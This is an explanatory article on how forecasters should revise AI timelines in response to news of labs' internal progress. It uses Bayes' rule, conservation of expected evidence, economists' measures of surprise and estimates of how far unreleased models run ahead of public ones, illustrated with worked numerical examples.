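# Updating AI timelines on news of a lab's internal progress

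## Timelines and the kinds of news that come out of AI labs

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all of a company's programming or matching the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Academics, forecasting groups, prediction markets and AI companies publish timelines, and their forecasts differ by decades. Much of the evidence they use is public, including test scores, company revenue and the growth of computing power. But companies also train models that they use in-house before release or never release, and outsiders learn about these models only through disclosures and leaks.

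The largest recent case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving them about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it likely that AI able to take over AI research would arrive in 2027. Before then, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the same report but barely changed his timelines because, as he wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had already made his major updates. How much a report should change someone's timelines depends on what they expected beforehand and how the information reached them.

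### Forecasts as distributions

Careful forecasters spread their probability over many dates rather than naming one, and a timeline, strictly speaking, is that whole distribution. For example, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, put a 10% chance on full automation of coding by the middle of 2027, 50% by the middle of 2032 and 90% by 2085. These dates are the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile of his distribution. Its lopsided shape is typical, because a milestone that has not arrived yet cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed for decades.

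Headlines about AI timelines give one number, and readers often cannot tell which statistic it is. The most likely year (the mode) is usually earlier than the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland complained that several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, had compared the group's old most likely year with a different statistic from its new model and reported the difference as a change of mind. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 when measured the same way both times.

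Even an accurate summary statistic captures only part of how a forecast changed. Suppose a forecaster considers two scenarios. In the fast one, the milestone arrives in 2027 or 2028, with all dates equally likely. In the slow one, it arrives at some point from 2029 through 2048. She initially gives the fast scenario a 25% probability and raises it to 40% after some news.

| Summary of her forecast | Before the news | After the news | Change |
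|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by end of 2028 | 25% | 40% | up 15 points |
| 10th percentile | October 2027 | July 2027 | about 4 months earlier |
| Median | September 2035 | May 2032 | 3 years 4 months earlier |

Her 10th percentile falls inside the fast picture, which covers only two years, so it cannot move much. Her median falls inside the slow picture, where each percentage point of probability covers three months or more, so a modest shift of weight moves it a long way. A journalist citing the 10th percentile could accurately report that her timeline had shortened by four months, while one citing the median could report three years.

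Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts also moved unevenly, but in the opposite direction. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he explained that he had thought it quite plausible that the length of programming tasks AI can complete would leap that year. Instead, it doubled about every 135 days, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days, but not a leap. He lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%.

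### What the milestones mean

The AI Futures Project uses three milestones that recur in arguments about lab news. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines *Automated Coder* (AC) as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) is the point at which the company would rather rely on its AIs alone for research than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work, including AI research.

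"AGI" has no such agreed test. The AI Futures Project uses the word to mean TED-AI. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, already met that definition or came close. Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed and asked for clearer milestones. Anthropic prefers "powerful AI", by which it means, among other things, intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, a definition that Greenblatt examined in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

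The definition of a milestone can change a forecast more than any piece of news. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites this survey as a warning against relying on experts. The gap is smaller when one person forecasts two neighbouring milestones. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of "parity" in AI research by the end of 2028, meaning that a company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps 26% for full automation, where firing them would slow the work by only about 5%.

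The gap between the median dates for two milestones can be longer than the expected time between them. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and TED-AI were about 3.5 years apart, yet he expected the step between them to take about 1.75 years if parity came before 2035. Each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, which pushes the later median back further than the typical gap would.

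Forecasts also carry conditions, which people tend to omit when quoting them. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project said its dates are conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The group admitted that its members had not previously agreed on this, and that some had made a different assumption from the one its published materials implied. Greenblatt's figures mostly leave out aggressive policy responses but allow for ordinary regulation.

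Timelines also differ in which event they predict. In a post on thezvi, Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until a system with given abilities exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two people can therefore both say "AGI by 2029" and mean very different things. One may mean an even chance that AI meets OpenAI's definition by then in a world with ordinary politics, while the other may mean that 2029 is the most likely year for TED-AI if nobody intervenes.

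### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for changing a probability in the light of evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3: one part for, three parts against. The rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

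The forecaster in the table begins with odds of 1 to 3 on the fast picture, or a probability of 25%. An engineer at a lab then posts that the newest internal model has transformed her work. The forecaster estimates that she had a 60% chance of seeing such a post this month if the fast picture is right and a 30% chance if the slow one is. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2. Multiplying her starting odds by 2 gives odds of 2 to 3, which is a probability of 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, as the table shows. If she had estimated a 60% chance under both pictures, the ratio would be 1 and her forecast should not change, however dramatic the post's wording.

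The AI Futures Project applies the same reasoning, without numbers, to company researchers who keep predicting that AI research will soon be automated. If nobody at the companies thought AC possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must count a little in its favour. The group gives this little weight because many other researchers expect longer timelines.

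Likelihood ratios multiply only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Ten posts that repeat one leak are close to being one piece of evidence.

### Who saw it and who passed it on

A *secondhand report* is a claim about a lab's progress that reaches the reader through someone other than the person who observed it. Most lab news is secondhand. It is hard to judge how reliable a report is without knowing who observed the progress and who relayed the claim, though knowing both is not enough to settle the question.

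In an anonymous leak, a pseudonymous account posts something seen by a person with access, perhaps an employee or a customer whose account has received a test version. The reader usually knows neither the poster nor the source. Some leakers don't need an insider. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* mentions Tibor Blaho, who finds things by reverse engineering and so reports what he has seen himself.

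A leaked document is written by someone inside the company who observed or decided something. A second person takes a copy outside the company, and it often passes through a journalist too. Unlike a rumour, it can reach the public in its author's own words, but the public sees only the pages that somebody chose to release.

In a staff remark, someone who has seen the lab's progress describes it directly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to METR's findings in a long post on X, writing that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". A hint is less definite, because readers supply much of its content themselves. When an OpenAI employee posted about Codex, the company's coding agent, Axios found readers using the post to guess the release date of the next Astra model, some by numerology.

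Executive forecasts are another kind of news, because they concern something nobody has observed yet. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The company's leaders had seen internal results that outsiders had not, but they passed on only their judgement of where those results were heading.

An official metric is a count or score that a company takes of itself and publishes. Anthropic has released a graph of how much of its research and development work AI does at each level of automation. It also tracks its models on AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Other company figures are based on opinion. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in Anthropic's staff surveys, where employees estimate their own speed, coding *uplift* (the factor by which AI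 assistance multiplies the speed of the work) rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months.

A system card is the technical document that a company publishes alongside a new model, with the results of its tests. The company both makes the observations and reports them, but outsiders can later hold it to what it published. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up in its progress at 1.5 times or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.7 times from the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR later arrived at 1.9 times by including models that Anthropic had not released.

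That estimate came from an outside audit, in which an independent group examines the company's own records. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes the arrangement. Anthropic invited METR in, gave it internal data over about eleven weeks and let it interview staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic also kept the right to redact, and by METR's account it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR's researchers therefore got their information secondhand from Anthropic's staff and systems, and the public saw only what both organizations allowed to be published.

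An auditor can also compare what a company publishes with what it keeps private. METR read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged that the public version understated the acceleration under way. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

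One item can belong to several of these types at once. Anthropic employees told METR in informal polls on Slack, the office chat service, how much faster they worked with AI. METR published the results in an audit and newspapers relayed them, but they are still staff remarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times normal on average. Infobae reported the same polls as "up to" 12 times and included METR's warning that they were very weak evidence.

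### How a rumour spreads

In August 2026, Axios described how a rumour usually spreads. It might begin with "leo", a leaker on X whom Axios calls reliable, who has more than 34,000 followers and a Discord channel where people discuss the leaks. "Chubby", the account of Kim Isenberg, relays the post to more than 130,000 followers. Then an AI writer, investor or chief executive adds speculation based on Chubby's version, and the rumour spreads from there. The audience grows at each step, but the people repeating the claim have not necessarily seen any evidence themselves, so someone who sees it three times in an afternoon may have only one observation behind it.

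Sometimes the chain starts with a theory rather than an observation. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had already trained a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. Within about a day, AI news accounts were sharing this with siren emojis. If true, it would bear on timelines, since it concerns AI speeding up AI development. Another rumour that week was that Anthropic was testing a successor to its Fable 5 model on some accounts. That was mostly news about a release date, so a forecaster could believe it completely without changing a forecast of SAR.

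Rumours also change how much the official announcement should move a forecast. Investors call news *priced in* when a share's price already reflects it. If everybody expects a record profit, the price rises beforehand and may not move on the announcement. In forecasting, the term covers anything that a forecast already reflected before the report appeared. Greenblatt used it in Redwood Research's 2026 post to avoid double counting, noting that he had always expected progress to speed up as AI came closer to automating research. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, asked people startled by METR's report, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" The *surprise* is the difference between their answer and what METR reported.

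## Separating the surprise in a report from what was expected

Mowshowitz's question to people startled by METR's report has a counterpart in probability theory. A forecaster who hears news she thought likely can change her estimate only by a limited amount, which depends on how much she would have changed it if the news had not come.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Take a hypothesis H, such as the fast scenario from the earlier table, and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up. *Conservation of expected evidence* is the rule that a forecaster's probability for H today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after looking, each weighted by its chance of coming about. Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives it in two lines:

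P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The first line holds because, if H is true, E either turns up or doesn't. The second line applies the definition of conditional probability to each term, where P(H | E) means the probability of H once E has turned up.

The forecaster who read the engineer's post can check that she obeyed the rule. By her earlier figures, the chance of seeing such a post was 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 30%, or 37.5%. The post raised her estimate to 40%, and a month without one would have lowered it to 16%. The weighted average of those two estimates is 0.375 × 40% + 0.625 × 16%, which equals the 25% she started from.

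So she could not have decided in advance to count a post as a sign of fast progress and to ignore a month without one. The change in her estimate if the evidence appears, multiplied by the probability that it appears, has to equal the opposite change if it doesn't, multiplied by the probability that it doesn't. Here 15 points × 0.375 equals 9 points × 0.625. When she is nearly certain she will see something, seeing it can change her estimate only a little, but not seeing it may have to change her estimate a lot.

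This is why steady progress should barely change the forecast of someone who expected it. Suppose she is 90% sure that the next model will continue the recent trend. She gives full automation of coding by 2030 a 40% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so her forecast today is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10%, or 37%. An on-trend model would raise her forecast 3 points to 40%, while a disappointing one would lower it 27 points to 10%. If her forecast jumps to 55% when an on-trend model is released, either she had not really believed in the trend or she has noticed something else about the model.

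The three-point rise is justified because she had given an on-trend model only a 90% chance, and the report removed the remaining 10% of doubt. People who call news "priced in" sometimes overlook this and talk as if the forecast should stay exactly where it was.

A forecaster whose median is mid-2030 has four years to go in mid-2026 and three in mid-2027. But if progress during that year was as steady as she expected, her median is still mid-2030, and she has no reason to announce that her timeline has shortened.

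The AI Futures Project brought its medians forward by about a year and a half in the first quarter of 2026, explaining that AI coding agents had progressed faster than its members expected. Kokotajlo had thought that METR's time horizon, the length of programming task that AI can complete, was doubling every 5.5 months, and he cut his estimate to 4. AI kept improving, but in August the group reported that its timelines "haven't changed much" and were only slightly shorter. This is roughly what one would expect, since its members had by then built a fast trend into their forecasts. The comparison is imperfect because the group also reworked its model between the two updates, and part of the earlier shift came from a new version of METR's measure and a second look at old data rather than from surprise.

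Greenblatt's case is easier to interpret because he had a number to compare with the result. He had expected AI's time horizon on large programming tasks with easily checked results to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. He wrote for Redwood Research that the ratio turned out to be about 20, which was about 5 times what he had expected. He had also expected AI to progress a bit more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to progress a good deal faster.

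### How economists measure surprise

Financial markets offer a good place to study surprise, because governments publish economic figures on a schedule and somebody usually asks traders beforehand what they expect. Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues (2002), in *Micro Effects of Macro Announcements*, used a survey firm that telephoned about forty money managers every Friday and reported their median forecast for each of the coming week's figures. For every release they calculated

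surprise = (announced figure − median forecast) / standard deviation of such gaps

The division puts very different figures on the same scale. A surprise of 1 means the forecast missed by a typical amount for that figure, whether the figure counts jobs or dollars of exports.

They then matched these surprises to exchange rates recorded every five minutes from 1992 to 1998. The expected part of an announcement generally had no effect, but a surprise of 1 in the American jobs figure moved the dollar by 0.16% against the German mark almost at once. That is a large move, since the rate changed by more than 0.10% in fewer than one in a hundred five-minute intervals. For the trade balance the response was 0.14%, and surprises accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in the dollar–mark rate just after the releases.

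The order of the releases also mattered. Surprises in durable goods orders moved the dollar by 0.09% against the mark, but surprises in factory orders, which overlap with durable goods orders and come out later, had no statistically clear effect on the exchange rate. Andersen and colleagues concluded that traders already knew most of the information in the later figure. Consumer prices were an exception, since they seemed to matter more than producer prices despite coming out later. Similarly, anyone who had followed Anthropic's system cards had less to learn from METR's estimate of the company's speed-up than someone who had not.

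A survey can also be out of date by the time the figure is released. Bond yields move when traders change their expectations, so economists have tested whether yield changes in the few days between the survey and the release helped predict the announced figure. For most figures, they didn't. Published AI forecasts are often months old, so the gap between a new report and someone's last published forecast can easily overstate how surprised that person was.

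Kuttner (2000), in *Monetary Policy Surprises and Interest Rates*, took expectations from market prices instead of a survey. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, sets a target for the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. Traders can buy and sell futures contracts that pay out according to that rate's average over the month, so the price of a contract implies the average they expect. If the Fed does what they expect, the price stays where it is. If the price jumps, the jump measures the surprise. It has to be scaled up, because a change in the middle of a month affects only the days that remain:

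surprise = (days in the month / days remaining) × change in the rate implied by the futures price

Suppose that on the 10th of a 30-day month the Fed cuts its target by 0.25 percentage points and the implied rate falls by 0.10. The surprise is 30/20 × 0.10, or 0.15 points, and traders had expected the other 0.10.

Kuttner used this method to split 42 changes made to the target between June 1989 and February 2000. When the Fed raised rates by 0.75 points in November 1994, traders had expected 0.61 points of that. They had expected none of the 0.25-point cut in October 1998. In June 1999 the Fed raised its target by 0.25 points, but futures prices had implied a rise of 0.29, so the surprise was that rates would be slightly lower than traders had thought. A report from an AI lab can likewise describe rapid acceleration and still give a forecaster grounds to lengthen her timeline, if she had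 expected even more.

He then measured how interest rates on American government debt responded that day. The table gives his results in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for each percentage-point change in the Fed's target.

| Debt maturing in | Response to the whole change | Response to the expected part | Response to the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 | 12 | 50 |
| 1 year | 22 | 0 | 73 |
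| 10 years | 4 | −7 | 32 |
| 30 years | 0 | −8 | 19 |

Only the three-month response to the expected part is statistically significant. The estimates for short-term debt are less settled than they appear in the table. *Assessing Monetary Policy Effects Using Daily Fed Funds Futures Contracts* (Hamilton, 2007) lists the results that Kuttner eventually published in 2001, in which the three-month response to a surprise is 79 basis points. The one-year and ten-year responses hardly changed.

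Kuttner's split shows that long-term interest rates respond clearly to the part of the Fed's rate change that traders had not foreseen. An economist who looked only at the whole change, with the expected part mixed in, would conclude that the Fed had little influence on those rates. It is just as easy to misjudge a forecaster who barely updates after a dramatic report. She may be ignoring the evidence, or she may have expected most of it, and her reaction alone does not show which.

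Measured surprises can also be badly wrong. Hamilton gives the example of 31 December 1990, when the overnight rate plunged for reasons unrelated to the Fed's target. The futures rate fell by 23 basis points. With one day of the month left, Kuttner's formula would multiply that fall by 31 and give a surprise of more than seven percentage points, even though the Fed changed nothing that day. Kuttner did not apply the formula to the last three days of a month, but the example shows how a small error in measuring expectations can produce a huge apparent surprise.

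Weekly surveys and futures markets don't cover most of what goes on inside AI companies, so a forecaster has to write down her own expectation before she reads the report, along with a guess at how far off she might be.

### Allowing for error in the report

Currency traders could take the announced jobs figure more or less at face value. A rumour about an unreleased model may be well off the mark even if everyone who passed it on was honest. If a forecaster can say roughly how uncertain she was beforehand and how far such reports tend to miss, a standard formula tells her how much of the surprise to accept:

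revision = K × (reported − expected)

K = prior variance / (prior variance + report variance)

A variance is the square of a standard deviation. The prior variance measures her uncertainty before the report, and the report variance measures the size of the report's likely error. K lies between 0 and 1, approaching 1 for a report she can trust completely and 0 for one that is nearly all noise.

Suppose she expects a company's next model to gain 6 points on a capability index, with a standard deviation of 3. A rumour puts the gain at 9, and she thinks such rumours have a typical error of 4. Then K is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36. The surprise is 3 points, so she raises her estimate by 0.36 × 3, or about 1.1 points, to 7.1. The rumoured gain is 50% larger than she expected, but her estimate rises by only 18%. Her standard deviation also falls from 3 to 2.4.

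A rumour of 9 points should not have startled her. Given her own uncertainty and the rumour's likely error, she should have expected a rumoured figure to differ from her estimate by about 5 points (the square root of 9 + 16). On the scale Andersen and colleagues used, the rumour's surprise is 0.6.

Suppose the company then publishes an official gain of 9 points, with a likely error of 1. Her prior variance is now 2.4 squared, or 5.76, and K is 5.76/6.76, or about 0.85. She raises her estimate by another 1.6 points, to 8.7. The official figure moves her estimate more than the rumour did, even though both gave the same number, because she had good reason to doubt the leak and had adjusted for only about a third of the surprise.

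Two people can also agree on how reliable a rumour is and still react to it differently, because one was more confident in her forecast beforehand. If the forecaster had started with a standard deviation of 1, K would have been 0.06 and she would have moved her forecast by less than 0.2 points. With a standard deviation of 6, K would have been 0.69 and she would have moved it by about 2 points.

The formula assumes that reports are as likely to be too low as too high. That is doubtful for leaks, since people have more reason to pass on an exciting result than a dull one. If she thinks such leaks run about 2 points too high, she should subtract them before applying the formula. The surprise then shrinks to 1 point and the revision to about 0.4.

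The formula also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, an assumption that can fail badly for extreme claims. If the rumour had put the gain at 30 points, she would raise her estimate by 8.6 under the formula, even though somebody had probably made the rumour up. For a claim like that, she does better to go back to the likelihood ratio and ask how often people post such things when they are false.

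### When expected news does not arrive

If news of a result would shorten a timeline, the absence of that news has to lengthen it. One month without news usually lengthens it only slightly, but the effect accumulates over many months.

After reading the engineer's post, the forecaster puts 40% on the fast scenario and has a median of May 2032. She now picks a result to watch for, such as an announcement that AI agents have completed a month-long research project without help. She thinks a lab has a 10% chance of announcing this in any given month if the fast scenario is right, and a 5% chance if the slow one is.

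A month passes with no announcement. The probability of that was 90% in the fast scenario and 95% in the slow one, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.95. Her odds on the fast scenario fall from 0.667 to 0.632, and her probability drops from 40% to 38.7%. Her median moves four months later, to September 2032. An announcement would have doubled her odds, raised her probability to 57% and brought her median forward to October 2028.

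The 7% chance that her probability would rise by 17 points balances the 93% chance that it would fall by 1.3, as it must. The shifts in her median do not balance, because the rule covers probabilities and averages but not medians. After six quiet months, her probability of the fast scenario would be down to 32.5% and her median would be March 2034.

How much she can learn from silence depends on whether she would have heard about a result. If labs in the fast scenario kept half of such results to themselves, the chance of an announcement would be 5% a month in both scenarios, and silence would not favor either one. AI companies do hold back models and results, so silence from a lab is weaker evidence than the absence of a new model from public test rankings. She also needs to name the result in advance, because there is always something AI has not done yet, and a forecaster who chooses it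 afterwards can make any month look disappointing.

She also shouldn't multiply the monthly likelihood ratios as if the months were independent. If one delayed project at one company explains all six quiet months, they are much weaker evidence than six independent months would be.

### Predictable updates

At the start of those six months, the forecaster could have worked out that she had about a 65% chance of hearing nothing throughout, and so would probably lengthen her timeline six times in a row. That looks like a mistake, because if she can predict how her forecast will change, it seems she should change it immediately.

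The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up this problem in 2023, after noticing that people, including himself, grew more worried about an AI catastrophe each time a better model came out. He argued that someone who already expects AI to get much better should already be about as worried as she will be, on average, when it does. He was writing about the probability of disaster, but the same reasoning applies to the date of a milestone.

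In Carlsmith's main example, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. She would put the chance of disaster at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be 42%. Carlsmith suspected that many people give a much lower number because they can't vividly imagine such a model. In advance, they might say 20% for the frightening case, which makes 18% overall, and then jump to 50% when they see the model.

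He thought he had made this error in his own report. In 2021 he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that, on seeing such systems, he would be about 92% sure of being safe. He did not expect to feel nearly that confident, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

He used conservation of expected evidence to show that nobody should think her probability for something has more than a 1 in 2 chance of later doubling, or more than a 1 in 10 chance of rising tenfold. For example, a forecaster might give AC by the end of 2027 a 10% chance but think it 60% likely that she will one day say 20%. Those cases alone bring the average of her future forecasts to at least 12%, so her current 10% is too low.

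The same arithmetic applies to a particular report. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's audit of a lab will find a further speed-up, and that this finding would raise her probability for some milestone to 60%. Then her probability today must be at least 48% (0.8 × 60%), even if a disappointing audit would lower it to zero. If it is 30%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, and she can work out which before the audit.

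The limit applies to the average size of future changes, but Carlsmith was clear that their direction can be predictable. In one of his examples, a traveller on a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead and thinks that one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. She has an 80% chance of passing that point without seeing a sign, which would raise her estimate by only two points, to 10%. She has a 20% chance of seeing the sign, in which case her estimate falls to zero.

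Some rationalists, members of a community devoted to reasoning better, miss this distinction when they complain that anyone whose probability has been creeping upward should notice the trend and jump to the end of it. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives the counterexample of a person who believes that AI will bring an apocalypse unless somebody first solves the problem of controlling it. Each month without a solution predictably raises her probability of an apocalypse slightly, but a convincing solution would lower it sharply, and the small chance of that large fall keeps her current probability down. For a forecaster waiting for an announcement from a lab, the directions are reversed. Each month without one slightly lowers the forecaster's probability that advanced AI will arrive soon, while the small chance of an announcement that would raise it sharply keeps the current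 probability up.

A jump can still be right. If her long timeline rests on one specific obstacle and AI overcomes it, *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* agrees that she should give up that whole argument at once. Falling back on a new obstacle each time would be stubborn.

A run of changes in one direction can even mean that the forecaster has gone too far. In a comment on the essay, a reader imagines hearing one person after another announce a new belief, without knowing that they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose five employees each post about the same impressive demonstration at their lab. A forecaster who started at 25% should treat the posts as roughly one piece of evidence, double her odds once, and go to 40%. If she doubles her odds for every post, she ends up at 91%. Extrapolating from her recent changes would then take her even higher, when she should move back toward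 40%.

Professional forecasters' predictions also drift steadily. *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) starts from the finding that these forecasters' errors are biased and partly predictable from their last revisions. In the paper's simulations, forecasters who follow Bayes' rule produce the same patterns, which can look irrational, if they don't know which model of the economy is correct and have to learn it from slow-moving data. Similarly, an AI forecaster unsure whether time horizons double every seven months or every four could revise in one direction for a long time as she learns, and seem sluggish only in hindsight. The simulations show that Bayesian learning can produce such a run of revisions, but they don't prove that it did in any given case.

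Carlsmith's limit is the better guide when a forecaster can say what news she expects and what she would conclude from it. She can rarely follow the advice to update all the way, because she would need to know where the trend will stop. But his limit also depends on her having thought carefully about the original number. He conceded that if an old estimate was careless, its author should correct it rather than restrict her changes to look consistent. The limit also depends on her trusting her future self. A person who is afraid of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today because of that.

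Frequent reversals are harder to excuse than a steady drift. Suppose a forecaster goes from 20% to 30% whenever a new model impresses her, and back to 20% in the lull that follows. By the rule, each rise can have at most a 2 in 3 chance and each fall at most a 7 in 8 chance. Before the first rise, she should have given ten such round trips in a row a probability of less than 0.5%. If she has made ten, she is probably reacting to short-term changes in mood.

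The AI Futures Project's record shows how extrapolating from past updates can mislead. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been drifting later, and a follower who took the advice to update all the way would have pushed it later still. But in early 2026, the project's update described above, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", moved its medians earlier.

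## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

Forecasters follow AI progress mostly through public models. But milestones such as Automated Coder (AC) depend on what a leading company can do with its best model, released or not. Anyone who forecasts AC from public test scores therefore has to assume a *lead*, the number of months a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Suppose a forecaster extrapolates public scores and finds that released models will be good enough for AC in June 2030. If she thinks the leading lab is three months ahead, she should expect AC in March 2030. If she forecasts June 2030 instead, she is assuming a lead of zero, perhaps without realizing it.

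If a forecaster assumed that unreleased models run three months ahead of public ones, news that "the lab has something better" should move her date only if the lead is longer than that. The statement is often true however fast AI is progressing. A company that finishes a better model every six months and releases each one a month later has something better than its public model for one month in every six. If it finishes a model every two months and takes four months to release each one, it always has two better models in reserve. A forecaster who already believed the company had better models in reserve would give the rumour a likelihood ratio of about 1. She would learn more from the model's test scores, or from the date when the company finished training it.

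For forecasts about released systems, a longer internal lead can be a reason to expect later dates rather than earlier ones. If a prediction market pays out when the public can use an AI with a given ability, a company that holds its models back longer delays the payout.

### What insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research compared a job at a frontier AI company, with all its private information, to a crystal ball that shows everything he would know some number of months from now. He asked how many months ahead the crystal ball would have to show to be as useful as the job to someone trying to make AI turn out well. His median guess was 2.5 months, and the company staff he had asked gave similar answers.

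Shlegeris thinks most of that value comes from learning about safety practice. Employees know how their company shapes a model's character, how it combines safety training with capability training, which problems turn up and how the company handles them. Outsiders know little of this. Employees can also see whether their colleagues take evidence of dangerous behaviour seriously. Some told him that what they learned inside moderately changed their view of the risks, while others said it made little difference.

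He thought insiders had a smaller advantage in knowing what models can do. They knew what OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1 could do long before the public did, but by the time he was writing, companies were releasing most models soon after training and testing them. Insiders also misjudge models. The public reaction to ChatGPT surprised the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was better than many employees of American companies had expected.

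Shlegeris ranked algorithms last because he doubted that companies have many important technical secrets. Outsiders can learn a good deal about how training works from open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are not far behind the best closed models. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. Shlegeris conceded that this probably understates how far behind the developers of open-weight models are in know-how, since many of them train on the output of closed models.

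He also listed some secrets that had mattered. Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI learned early how much models improve when they practise reasoning step by step.

A forecaster should probably give algorithms more weight than Shlegeris does. He values a secret by how much it helps with safety. A more efficient way of training models might not help with safety but would bring every milestone closer. His 2.5 months is therefore not an estimate of how far ahead the labs' models are, and his reasoning suggests a smaller number for model capabilities alone.

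Shlegeris was "not very sure" of the figure and hoped that someone would run a proper survey. The figure applies to a well-connected researcher who hears gossip from several companies, so someone who relies on published information would gain more from a job inside one of them. But an employee sees only part of one company. Shlegeris also warned that if AI progress speeds up, 2.5 months could bring far more news than it does now.

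### How long companies have held models back

| Model | Start of the lag | End of the lag | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of the main training run | Public release | About 7 months |
| o1 | Earliest known work, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, February 2026 | Published test results, April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | First publicity, May 2026 | Still unreleased in late July 2026 | At least 2 months |
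| Anthropic's "Model 2" | End of training, July 2026 | Still unreleased on 5 November 2026 | At least 3 months |

The first two figures are Shlegeris's. He measured o1's lead from Q*, the name under which news of the work leaked. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) puts GPT-4's lead at six months, counting from when OpenAI's staff could use it. Shlegeris wrote "one month" for Mythos Preview, but 42 days passed between its first internal use on 24 February and 7 April, the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The Indian Express gives the training date of Model 2, one of three models that Anthropic finished between July and October.

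The lags are not strictly comparable, because they start and end at different events. A lab may also publish a model's test results without making the model widely available. Outsiders could read about Mythos Preview in April, but most couldn't try it. Later in 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms: Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, without those safeguards, for a few trusted partners. A forecaster can learn about a model's research ability from published scores, but she should not assume that she has used everything the company has.

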